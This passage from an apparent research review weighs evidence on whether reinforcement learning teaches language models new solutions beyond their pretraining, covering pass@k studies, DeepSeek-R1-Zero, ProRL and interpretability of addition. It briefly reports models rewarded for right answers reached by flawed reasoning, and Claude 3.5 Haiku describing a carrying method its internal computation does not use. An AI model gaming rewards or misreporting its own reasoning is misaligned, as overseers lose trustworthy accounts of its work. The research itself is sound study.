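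The partial reward served the same purpose as the stepwise checker in the earlier arithmetic. It brought the model to a point where it produced complete solutions often enough for the pass/fail reward to reinforce them. But on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the partial reward rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial reward, but only with some kinds of puzzle. After some basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised matching repeated colour patterns, and another practised reading colours as binary numbers and comparing them. The two kinds of practice were about equally difficult, but the first copy then mastered the target family while the second stayed at a low success rate. Difficulty alone therefore does not predict what a model can learn next, and a useful version of the distributional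 account has to consider which steps the practice makes more probable.

These experiments show that a model can come to routinely produce a solution that was once too rare to appear in thousands of samples. They are weaker evidence against the strong claim, because people may already know a solution that is new to the model. A programmer could solve the pattern puzzles by tracking how much of the pattern has matched so far, which is a textbook technique. The researchers did not compare the model's programs with human ones.

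In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the starting point more completely by training models from scratch. Each model had 100 million weights and learned from 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic stories, so the researchers knew exactly what it had read. The stories took 2 to 10 operations to solve. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

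They then trained copies of the starting model by reward on problems of different lengths. The copies trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model solved occasionally, improved the most. With 128 attempts per problem, these copies solved up to 42 percentage points more of the harder problems than the starting model did. The gains included problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved and these copies had not been trained on. Training within the original range made correct answers to problems in that range more frequent, but did not increase the number the model could solve in 128 attempts.

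Practice on shorter problems made success on longer ones more likely, an effect that the theorems with fixed features leave out. But such practice doesn't always help. In OMEGA, Sun, Hu and colleagues trained a model to find greatest common divisors at the four lowest levels of difficulty, and its accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3%.

A second experiment varied how much of a model's initial training data used a particular setting. The same arithmetic problem can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained models on long problems in one setting, mixed with a varying share of two-operation problems in another. Half of the later reward training used the second setting, with problems of up to 20 operations.

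The reward training failed in the second setting when that setting had made up none of the original training data, or only 0.1%. When it had made up 1%, the model learned to solve even the longest problems in it. This is close to an ideal test of the distributional account, because the researchers changed the starting data, kept the reward training the same and saw a large difference. The failure at 0.1% matters as much as the success at 1%, because the model had seen the setting before, but too rarely for that amount of reward training to work.

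### Methods that have to change

Harder problems and new combinations can often be solved with familiar steps. OMEGA also tests problems where the familiar method becomes impractical. In one training problem, the model counts the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. The test problem asks for the number of words of length *n*, given *n* − 1 copies each of three letters. The number of cases grows quickly with *n*, but the model can subtract instead of listing them. With unlimited copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter use too many copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

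Sun, Hu and colleagues found that reward training helped on the familiar problems, but accuracy on the problems that needed a new approach stayed low, often at 0%. In the one case with a notable gain, of 10 points, the model still used the old method, on variants simple enough to allow it. On a test about the rank of matrices, training lowered accuracy from 70% to 40%. On the bouncing-ball programming problems, the trained model still solved almost none of those whose starting conditions make the ball repeat its path exactly.

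These failures are real, but they are weaker evidence of confinement than they may seem. The old method solved the training problems, and no reward favoured the new one, so neither account predicts that the model would switch. People already knew the shortcuts, and the model may well have read about them, so its failure to use them doesn't show that it was confined to human methods.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, came closer to a proper test because their reward did favour the missing method. They invented a number system with eleven renamed digits and arithmetic that wraps around after 10. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations to carry out, which suits working forward. Others gave the result, and the model had to find the starting number, which suits working backward.

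The researchers trained three versions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 2,048 worked examples each. The examples were all forward solutions for one version, all backward solutions for another, and an even mixture for the third. All three versions had about 80% accuracy on short problems before the researchers trained them with reinforcement learning on longer ones.

The mixed version started by choosing a direction at random, but it learned to choose the one that suited the problem and soon reached at least 95%. The other two versions levelled off at about 60% and 50%. Each got better at the method it knew, or stayed perfect at it, but made essentially no progress on problems that required the other method. The researchers saw no new method emerge in any version.

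This is some of the best evidence for the practical form of the strong claim. Two models learned different methods from their examples, and each kept using its own method after training on the same reward. But each was confined to the method in its examples, not to human methods in general. The reward training was also short, at most 1,000 steps or about 256,000 attempts, and it adjusted only a small set of added weights. Nobody measured how often the forward model tried working backward before this training. If it did so once in ten million attempts, the distributional account would predict the same result.

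### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI (2025) argues in *DeepSeek-R1* that a model trained to copy human reasoning is limited by its examples and cannot explore better ways of reasoning that people would not use. Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before they train it by reward, but DeepSeek skipped that step for a model it called R1-Zero.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. In mathematics and programming, training rewarded it for correct answers or programs that passed their tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. No part of the reward depended on how it reasoned. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The last two figures are well above the human competitors' average.

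DeepSeek used GRPO with 16 attempts at each question. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly an attempt affects the update:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If eight of 16 attempts are correct and each correct answer gets a reward of 1, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9. A correct attempt therefore gets more weight when successes are rare, but the model still has to produce one.

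R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek used each question 1.6 times on average, so each question received about 26 attempts. A method with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt would have appeared only about five times in the run. R1-Zero must therefore have built mostly on methods that already had a reasonable chance of appearing, or that became likelier during training.

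AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but R1-Zero, despite the similar name, started from a model that had already learned from a huge amount of human text. That model could solve about one AIME problem in six before it received any reward. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) says the result shows what pretraining followed by reinforcement learning can do without other later training. R1-Zero therefore can't tell us what a model could do without human examples.

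R1-Zero's behaviour also looks like human problem-solving. As training went on, it wrote longer answers, checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point, it began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that the model developed by itself. That may be true in the sense that nobody demonstrated it for these problems, but pretraining text contains plenty of examples of people writing this way. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that training makes such behaviour common by selecting useful patterns the model has already learned.

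R1-Zero did drift from ordinary human writing in one respect. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single answer. DeepSeek therefore restored human-like reasoning in R1, the model it intended people to use. It first trained R1 on thousands of examples written in a conversational style, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next, it fine-tuned the model on a mixture of selected answers and other material, about 800,000 samples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

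Comparing the two models doesn't cleanly test DeepSeek's suspicion, because R1 had several additional training stages and different rewards. The language reward is more informative because DeepSeek-AI tested its effect separately. It made the reasoning easier for people to follow but slightly lowered performance. Keeping to one language, however, is a very limited way of being human-like.

The experiment with forward and backward solutions only partly supports DeepSeek's argument. A model trained on examples of only one method did get stuck with it, much as DeepSeek feared. But a model trained on examples of both methods did far better than either of the others, because reinforcement learning could select between them. Whether demonstrations narrow or widen a model's later options seems to depend on how varied the demonstrations are.

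### Whether early training leaves a permanent mark

A network has a warm start when it begins training with weights learned from earlier data, as every language model trained by reward after pretraining does. If a warm start damages a network's ability to learn, pretraining on human text could permanently limit a model, even when the reward favours solutions unlike human ones.

There is good evidence that earlier training can make small networks perform worse on new data. In 2020 Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams trained networks to classify images, first on part of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks fitted the full dataset as well as networks trained on it from scratch, but did worse on new images. Shrinking the weights and adding random noise to them before the second stage largely closed the gap.

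Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a related problem in reinforcement learning in 2022 and called it the primacy bias. They trained a program to control a simulated body and had it practise excessively on its first few experiences. It then failed to learn properly from later ones. They addressed this by periodically resetting some or all of the network's weights while keeping the stored experiences. Performance dropped after each reset but soon recovered, and often ended higher than without resets. The program had already collected useful experience, so it was the weights that were preventing it from learning.

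Loss of plasticity is the broader term for a network's declining ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then repeated this with new pairs for thousands of tasks in a row. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation, the method Sutton described in the podcast, largely prevented the decline.

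None of this damage is specific to human data. Resets also show that it isn't permanent in every sense, since another network of the same design can learn what the damaged one could not. Resets are harder to apply to a language model, though. The control program could recover because it kept a store of its own experiences. A language model with all its weights reset would have to be trained on its original text again, and if that text came from people, the model would return to roughly the same starting probabilities. A closer equivalent would be to train a fresh network on solutions the old one had found during reinforcement learning. Replacing the reference model in the KL penalty, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, leaves the trained model's weights unchanged and changes only the model it is compared with.

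The results for small networks may not carry over directly to large language models. Those experiments often repeated a narrow set of data many times or changed the network's task abruptly. A large language model is trained on far more varied text and sees most of it only a few times. Still, some evidence suggests that long pretraining can make later training harder. In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues gave the same instruction fine-tuning to two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. But the fine-tuning was itself imitation, and a difference of that size is far smaller than an inability to learn would produce.

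The reward experiments suggest that language models can still learn a good deal after extensive pretraining. Qwen3-4B went from no successes to near-perfect scores on puzzles in an invented language, and R1-Zero's accuracy on competition problems rose fivefold. A model can learn something new and still keep its old habits, though, and neither experiment tested whether those habits had gone.

The forward and backward models could provide a more direct test. Researchers would train both with the same reward for much longer, adjust all their weights and make sure that each occasionally tried the other's method. They would then compare how often each model used each method and how accurate it was. If the backward method appeared in the forward model's attempts and earned more reward but still didn't become more common, that would be evidence of a lasting effect on the weights. If it became more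 common once it had appeared often enough, the model would originally have been confined by a shortage of successful attempts.

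## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems the starting model could not

Most language models trained with reinforcement learning practise on mathematics and programming problems rather than artificial tasks. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new solutions or only makes it more likely to produce ones it could already find. To test this, they give the starting model and the trained model many attempts at each problem.

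### Many attempts at each problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. At *k* = 1, it is ordinary accuracy. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should catch up with the trained model as *k* grows, because it eventually samples its rarer solutions. The trained model should stay ahead if training adds new solutions.

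A model can improve at *k* = 1 but get worse at a larger *k*. Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.01%. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model scores 45% on average and the starting model 15.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the starting model scores 96% and the trained model 51%, because the starting model will probably have solved the second problem at least once. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but it would need 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of doing so.

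Researchers usually estimate pass@k by drawing *n* attempts at a problem, counting the *c* correct ones and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* include no correct one. If 3 of 1,024 attempts are correct, for example, pass@256 is 58%. When *k* equals *n*, the formula gives each problem either 0 or 1, with no averaging. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve matters most for this question, but it is also the least certain part.

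### Starting models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a broad comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, each before and after reinforcement learning. The problems ranged from school word problems to AIME, the American competition on which DeepSeek tested R1-Zero. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. The largest *k* was 128 on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on the 2024 AIME problems.

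The trained models led at *k* = 1, but the starting models generally overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the starting model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues also compared which AIME problems were solved by each model in a pair with 7 billion weights. The starting model solved 23 of the 30, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

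The starting model does not always overtake the trained models when each gets many attempts. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with six different algorithms. On 821 other problems from the same collection, accuracy with one attempt rose from 10% to between 24% and 28%. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 69.1% of the problems at least once, and the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. On a different test, MATH500, all six trained models finished slightly ahead of the starting model. Longer training with one of the algorithms, GRPO, led to a clearer loss. After 450 steps, the share of the 821 problems solved within 256 attempts had fallen to 63.9%.

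It is unsurprising that few new solutions appeared, given how few attempts the training made at each problem. Each step used 128 problems with 8 attempts at each, so 450 steps gave each of the 2,000 problems about 230 attempts, compared with the 256 allowed in the test. If the starting model fails a problem in 256 attempts, 230 attempts during training will probably not produce a correct answer to reward. The model could still learn to solve such a problem by practising on others, as the artificial tasks showed, but this experiment gave it little opportunity to find rare solutions directly.

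Yue and colleagues also tried possible remedies. Making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its output was as varied as the starting model's, closed only part of the gap. Adding a weak KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, although one might expect the penalty to preserve the starting model's rarer solutions.

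### Probable text and new reasoning

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. Part of their evidence comes from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A model's perplexity on a text is 1 if it gives every token a probability of 1, and 2 if the average token is as uncertain as a coin toss. Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems and drew 16 answers to each from the starting model and 16 from the trained one. The starting model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was about the same as on the more probable of its own answers.

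This is weak evidence that the reasoning was the same, partly because there were only two problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it can hide a single decisive step. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1.20, replacing one ordinary token with a token that has a one-in-a-million chance raises the perplexity only to about 1.22. If the solution depends on that token, the starting model will find it about once in a million attempts, even though the answer as a whole looks like something it would readily write.

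Yue and colleagues found a different pattern for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The distilled version scored well above the starting model at every *k* they tested. They conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning does not.

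This result is the opposite of the usual expectation that imitation limits the solutions a model can find and reinforcement learning expands them. The small model imitated text from R1, which DeepSeek had trained partly by reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows that a small model can acquire solutions from outside its own distribution, but not whether R1 first acquired them from human text or from reinforcement learning.

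### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

In mathematics, the checker usually tests only the final answer, so a model that makes many attempts can succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model's wrong answers aren't uniform guesses, so this figure only indicates how serious the problem could be.

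Yue and colleagues checked whether the starting model's correct answers were just lucky guesses. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the model could sometimes guess the answer without any written reasoning, and the curves on the other 18 looked similar. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. They found at least one sound solution to 5 of 6 AIME problems for the starting model, not counting an ambiguous case, and to 4 of 6 for the trained model. On the school word problems, the figures were 24 of 25 for the starting model and 23 of 25 for the trained model.

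Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, nevertheless argue that pass@k overstates the starting models' ability. They propose counting an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They applied this measure to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-weight language model judged each piece of reasoning several times, and they checked some of its judgements by hand.

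On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model now stayed ahead at every *k*. The 2025 result matters more because the competition took place after the starting model's training cut-off, so the model couldn't have memorised the solutions. The difference was slight on two easier sets, MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the starting model found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes many physics questions, while the reward training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

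They also prove that GRPO tends to reinforce correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The main assumption is that correct reasoning produces correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose the rates are 90% and 10%, and a fifth of the attempts use correct reasoning. In a large enough group, the attempts with correct reasoning receive an average advantage of about 1.5 and the others about −0.4, so the updates favour correct reasoning.

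This theorem describes how training changes the frequency of reasoning that the model already produces, so it is compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim about existing solutions. Under this theorem, training can still reward bad reasoning, because a flawed attempt with the right answer receives a positive advantage. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

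The AIME results are a good reason not to count every success in a pass@k curve as a solution. But they are only as reliable as the judge, which might be biased toward reasoning laid out like a trained model's. The trained model's lead also depends on a limit of 1,024 attempts.

### Longer training and what it loses

In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if training continues long enough. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. They reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

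ProRL starts from a model with 1.5 billion weights and uses a modified form of GRPO. It includes a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model, as in the theoretical remedy described earlier. Four of ProRL's eight authors later joined Wu and colleagues in examining its models problem by problem. They gave the starting and trained models up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 on most other tests. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did.

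The second version of the ProRL model gained 48 problems and lost 175. Both models solved another 2,388, and neither solved the remaining 793. Other pairs also lost more problems than they gained:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
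| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 attempts, mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. If two identical models each have a one-in-8,192 chance of solving a problem per attempt, then after 8,192 attempts by each, the problem will look gained 23% of the time and lost 23% of the time. Chance produces gains and losses equally often, so it can't explain a split of 48 against 175, though it could easily explain 16 against 23.

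The raw counts of 48 problems gained and 175 lost also make gains look rarer than they are relative to the number of problems that could be gained. ProRL's starting model had already solved 2,563 problems and left only 841 unsolved. The second version of ProRL lost 6.8% of the solved problems and gained 5.7% of the unsolved ones. On mathematics alone, it lost 4.4% and gained 6.6%. The ratio of 48 to 175 therefore depends heavily on how much the starting model could already do. These percentages don't show that gains and losses are equally easy, because the solved and unsolved problems differ in kind.

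Some of the losses are probably forgotten facts. On the 433 short factual questions in the tests, the first version of ProRL gained 3 and lost 26. A model's ability to recall a fact within 2,048 attempts is weak evidence of how it solves problems.

### Hard graph colouring and other puzzles

In graph colouring, a model has to give each point in a network a colour so that linked points differ. On a hard set of these puzzles, the starting model for ProRL solved 12% with one attempt at each, and ProRL solved 96%. With 2,048 attempts at each puzzle, both models solved all of them. The trained model therefore needed far fewer attempts, but it solved no puzzles that the starting model could not eventually solve.

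On networks with 20 points, the starting model solved none of the puzzles in its first two attempts, while ProRL solved 88% in one. After 4,096 attempts, the starting model had solved 90% and ProRL had solved 100%. The starting model's success rate was still rising steeply, so a few thousand more attempts might have closed the gap.

On boxnet, a puzzle whose answer is a plan in a strict data format, ProRL's lead over the starting model grew from 7 percentage points with one attempt to 15 with 16,384. We would expect this if training had added solutions. Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL may have become better at combining steps it could already carry out separately, or may have learned to write answers in the required format. They corrected many of the starting model's formatting errors before marking its answers, but may have missed some.

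The opposite happened on puzzles about counting animals' legs, where the starting model eventually solved more than ProRL. With one attempt per puzzle, ProRL solved 28% and the starting model 4%. With more than a thousand attempts, the starting model solved 40%, while ProRL stayed at the 30% it had reached with two. On questions about family relationships, the starting model eventually solved all of them and ProRL solved 88%.

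Across five mathematics tests, ProRL's final answers to the same problem agreed with one another more often, but its wording didn't become more uniform. Its average uncertainty about the next token increased. A developer who watches only the variety of a model's text could therefore miss the loss of variety in its answers.

According to Wen and colleagues, AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that it kept its lead over its starting model on a set of recent programming problems with up to 1,024 attempts, and concluded that the starting model had been guessing on other tests. Wu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight version and its starting model 2,048 attempts at problems from the same collection. Both models solved the same 82 problems, the trained model alone solved one more, and the starting model alone solved two more. The two groups may have used different settings or problems,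 so this doesn't refute the developers' result, but it suggests that a lead at 1,024 attempts may not last with more attempts.

### Supervised training from the same start

Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one by imitating worked solutions and the other by reward with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of problems that each copy solved at least once in 256 attempts.

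| Test | Starting model | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| Olympiad | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

The ranking often changed with the number of attempts allowed. On the Minerva benchmark, the copy trained by reward solved 41% of problems with one attempt, while the copy trained by imitation solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the copy trained by imitation led by almost 12 percentage points.

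The two copies started from the same weights and practised on the same problems, so the comparison is cleaner than most. But the imitator saw complete solutions, including solutions to problems it might never have solved itself, while the other copy saw only whether its own attempts were right. Wu and colleagues don't say who or what wrote the worked solutions. If a stronger model did, the result resembles that of the distillation experiment by Yue and colleagues.

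The same network could solve more problems after a different kind of training. This matters for the distributional account because it shows that the network's limit under reinforcement learning was not a limit on what its weights could learn. The experiment also does not support the idea that imitation by itself narrows a model, although it can't show whether the imitated solutions were less human-like than the model's own.

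### Small amounts of help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make reward training work on problems where every attempt fails by adding a few solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones the model rarely or never solved. They then trained the model to imitate the teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. Finally, they trained it by reward on problems chosen to suit its current ability.

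Cai and colleagues tested this procedure on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, it raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting model, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, they counted 538 cases in which the starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After training, the models solved the problem in 226 of these cases, but they no longer solved it in 38 other cases where the starting model had.

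The results support the idea that a few examples can make a hopeless search feasible, much as the partial reward did for the Manufactoria puzzles. But the gains don't come from reinforcement learning alone. Cai and colleagues didn't report results for a model trained only to imitate the teacher's solutions, so it's unclear how much imitation and reinforcement learning each contributed. The teacher's solutions also brought in methods from outside the model, which a test of unaided reinforcement learning has to exclude.

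The starting scores may also be unreliable. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256, even though Wen and colleagues had used it to judge solutions to AIME problems. The test may have cut off the model's answers or failed to recognise them, in which case some of the improvement could come from learning to finish in time or to use the expected format. The published numbers are also inconsistent in places. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rates imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86.

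### Confinement to what?

All these comparisons test whether a trained model can solve problems its starting model could not. The strong claim is about whether a model can produce solutions that are not human-like. This is a different question because a starting model may already produce solutions that hardly anyone would write, particularly if it has thousands of attempts.

A pass@k test can correctly count a move as something the starting model could already do without showing why the move was remarkable. AlphaGo's move 37 had an estimated probability of one in 10,000. In 8,192 samples from a network that gave it this probability, the move would turn up at least once 56% of the time, so a pass@k test at that budget would probably count it as within the starting model's ability.

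A newly solved problem is also weak evidence that a model has gone beyond human-like solutions, because the checker records only whether the answer was right. People had already worked out the answers to the competition problems, so only the methods could be new, and none of these studies compared the models' solutions with a collection of human ones. The stricter test by Wen and colleagues checks only whether the reasoning is sound, and its judge could mark a valid method as faulty because it is unfamiliar.

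The evidence is also limited to models with at most 32 billion weights, which are small compared with leading commercial systems. In Wu and colleagues' results, the models with 14 billion weights lost far fewer problems than those with 1.5 billion. This might mean that larger models keep more of their abilities, but the models also differ in other ways, including the length and content of their training.

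The choice of starting model may matter even more. ProRL began with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to imitate R1's answers, so anything R1 discovered through reinforcement learning and passed on counts as part of the starting model. A series of models could move far from human text by alternating reinforcement learning and imitation, even if each round of reinforcement learning added very little to the model it started from. The comparison with ProRL covers only the last round.

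## Whether models trained on human work compute as people do

The representation premise is that a network trained to imitate people learns to encode problems internally as they do. Researchers have examined the internal workings of networks in considerable detail for addition and chess.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The individual units of such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a substitute for part of the model from 30 million artificial units, called features, that imitate its internal activity. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 6". The researchers then traced which active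 features influenced others as the model produced an answer.

For the sum 36+59, the trace contains parallel paths. One path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and leads to a feature for a sum near 92. Another combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

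To add 36 and 59, schoolchildren learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add it to 3 and 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described this method, but the paths they had traced work differently. They also traced the model's computation when they posed the sum in conversation, and found the same features as before. They explain that the model learns to describe addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever weight changes reduce its errors.

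Like many people, the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, so part of its method is still familiar. People learn to carry at school, but they may not add that way in their heads. Someone might estimate the total, work out the last digit separately and afterwards say that they carried.

### What the interventions established

A trace describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activity of features in the real model and watching its output.

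In one test, the model had to supply the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The text contains no sum, but the year can be found by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

Anthropic's researchers also intervened on 36+59. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, changing only the last digit. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted that path but did not affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the model uses both paths and that they are largely separate. The explanation is incomplete, however. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, as if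 the model had added 6 to itself, but it gave 91.

The interventions don't show that the model never carries. In this case its explanation came after the answer, but if it writes out its working first, a written carry could contribute to the result. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. The method also doesn't explain why the network moves particular information from one part of the text to another.

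The same model can also follow steps that a person would recognise. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. Here too, the network used more than one path at once, including a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

### Numbers as positions on clocks

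Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after it learned to imitate text, so its method of addition might not come from imitation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) provides better evidence because two of the three open models it studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, had learned only to predict text. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and the third model, Llama3.1-8B, 98.0%.

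All three models represent a number in a form that the researchers call a helix. It has one component that grows steadily with the number and four that go round in circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each circle works like a clock face. On a clock with *T* hours, the number *a* has the position

(cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*))

To add two numbers, the model turns each clock by both amounts. For 36+59, the clocks give:

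| Hours on the clock | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position after both turns | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | it is 95 |

The 100-hour clock would be enough if the model could read it precisely. If the reading is slightly off, the smaller clocks can correct it, much as the last-digit path does in Claude. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the models use clocks because adding along a straight line would be less accurate.

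To check that the models use the helix, the researchers ran a model on one sum and saved its internal state for the first number. They then ran it on a sum with a different first number, inserted the saved state, and measured how much the score of the first sum's answer rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by up to 8.34 points. Inserting a helix described by nine quantities instead raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the state hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the whole state.

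GPT-J, which has 28 layers, moves the two numbers' helices to the position where the answer will appear, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. The researchers suspect that the model turns the clocks using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, but they couldn't find this calculation in the network. The models may also use other methods, especially Llama, where the helix of the sum had a weaker effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that language models add using a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

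Human text probably helped determine the clocks' periods, since 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit numbers written in base ten. It is unlikely to be the source of the method, because in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found clocks in tiny networks that they trained only to add numbers and keep the remainder after division, with no human explanations to imitate.

Some features of the calculation follow from the way networks are built. Suppose a unit adds a contribution from each of two numbers and becomes active when the total is above zero. No such unit can be active for every pair that sums to 5 and inactive for all other pairs. Its totals for (1, 4) and (2, 3) have the same sum as its totals for (1, 3) and (2, 4), so if it is active for both correct pairs, it must also be active for at least one wrong pair. A network therefore needs an intermediate step, such as Claude's features for particular pairs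 of digits.

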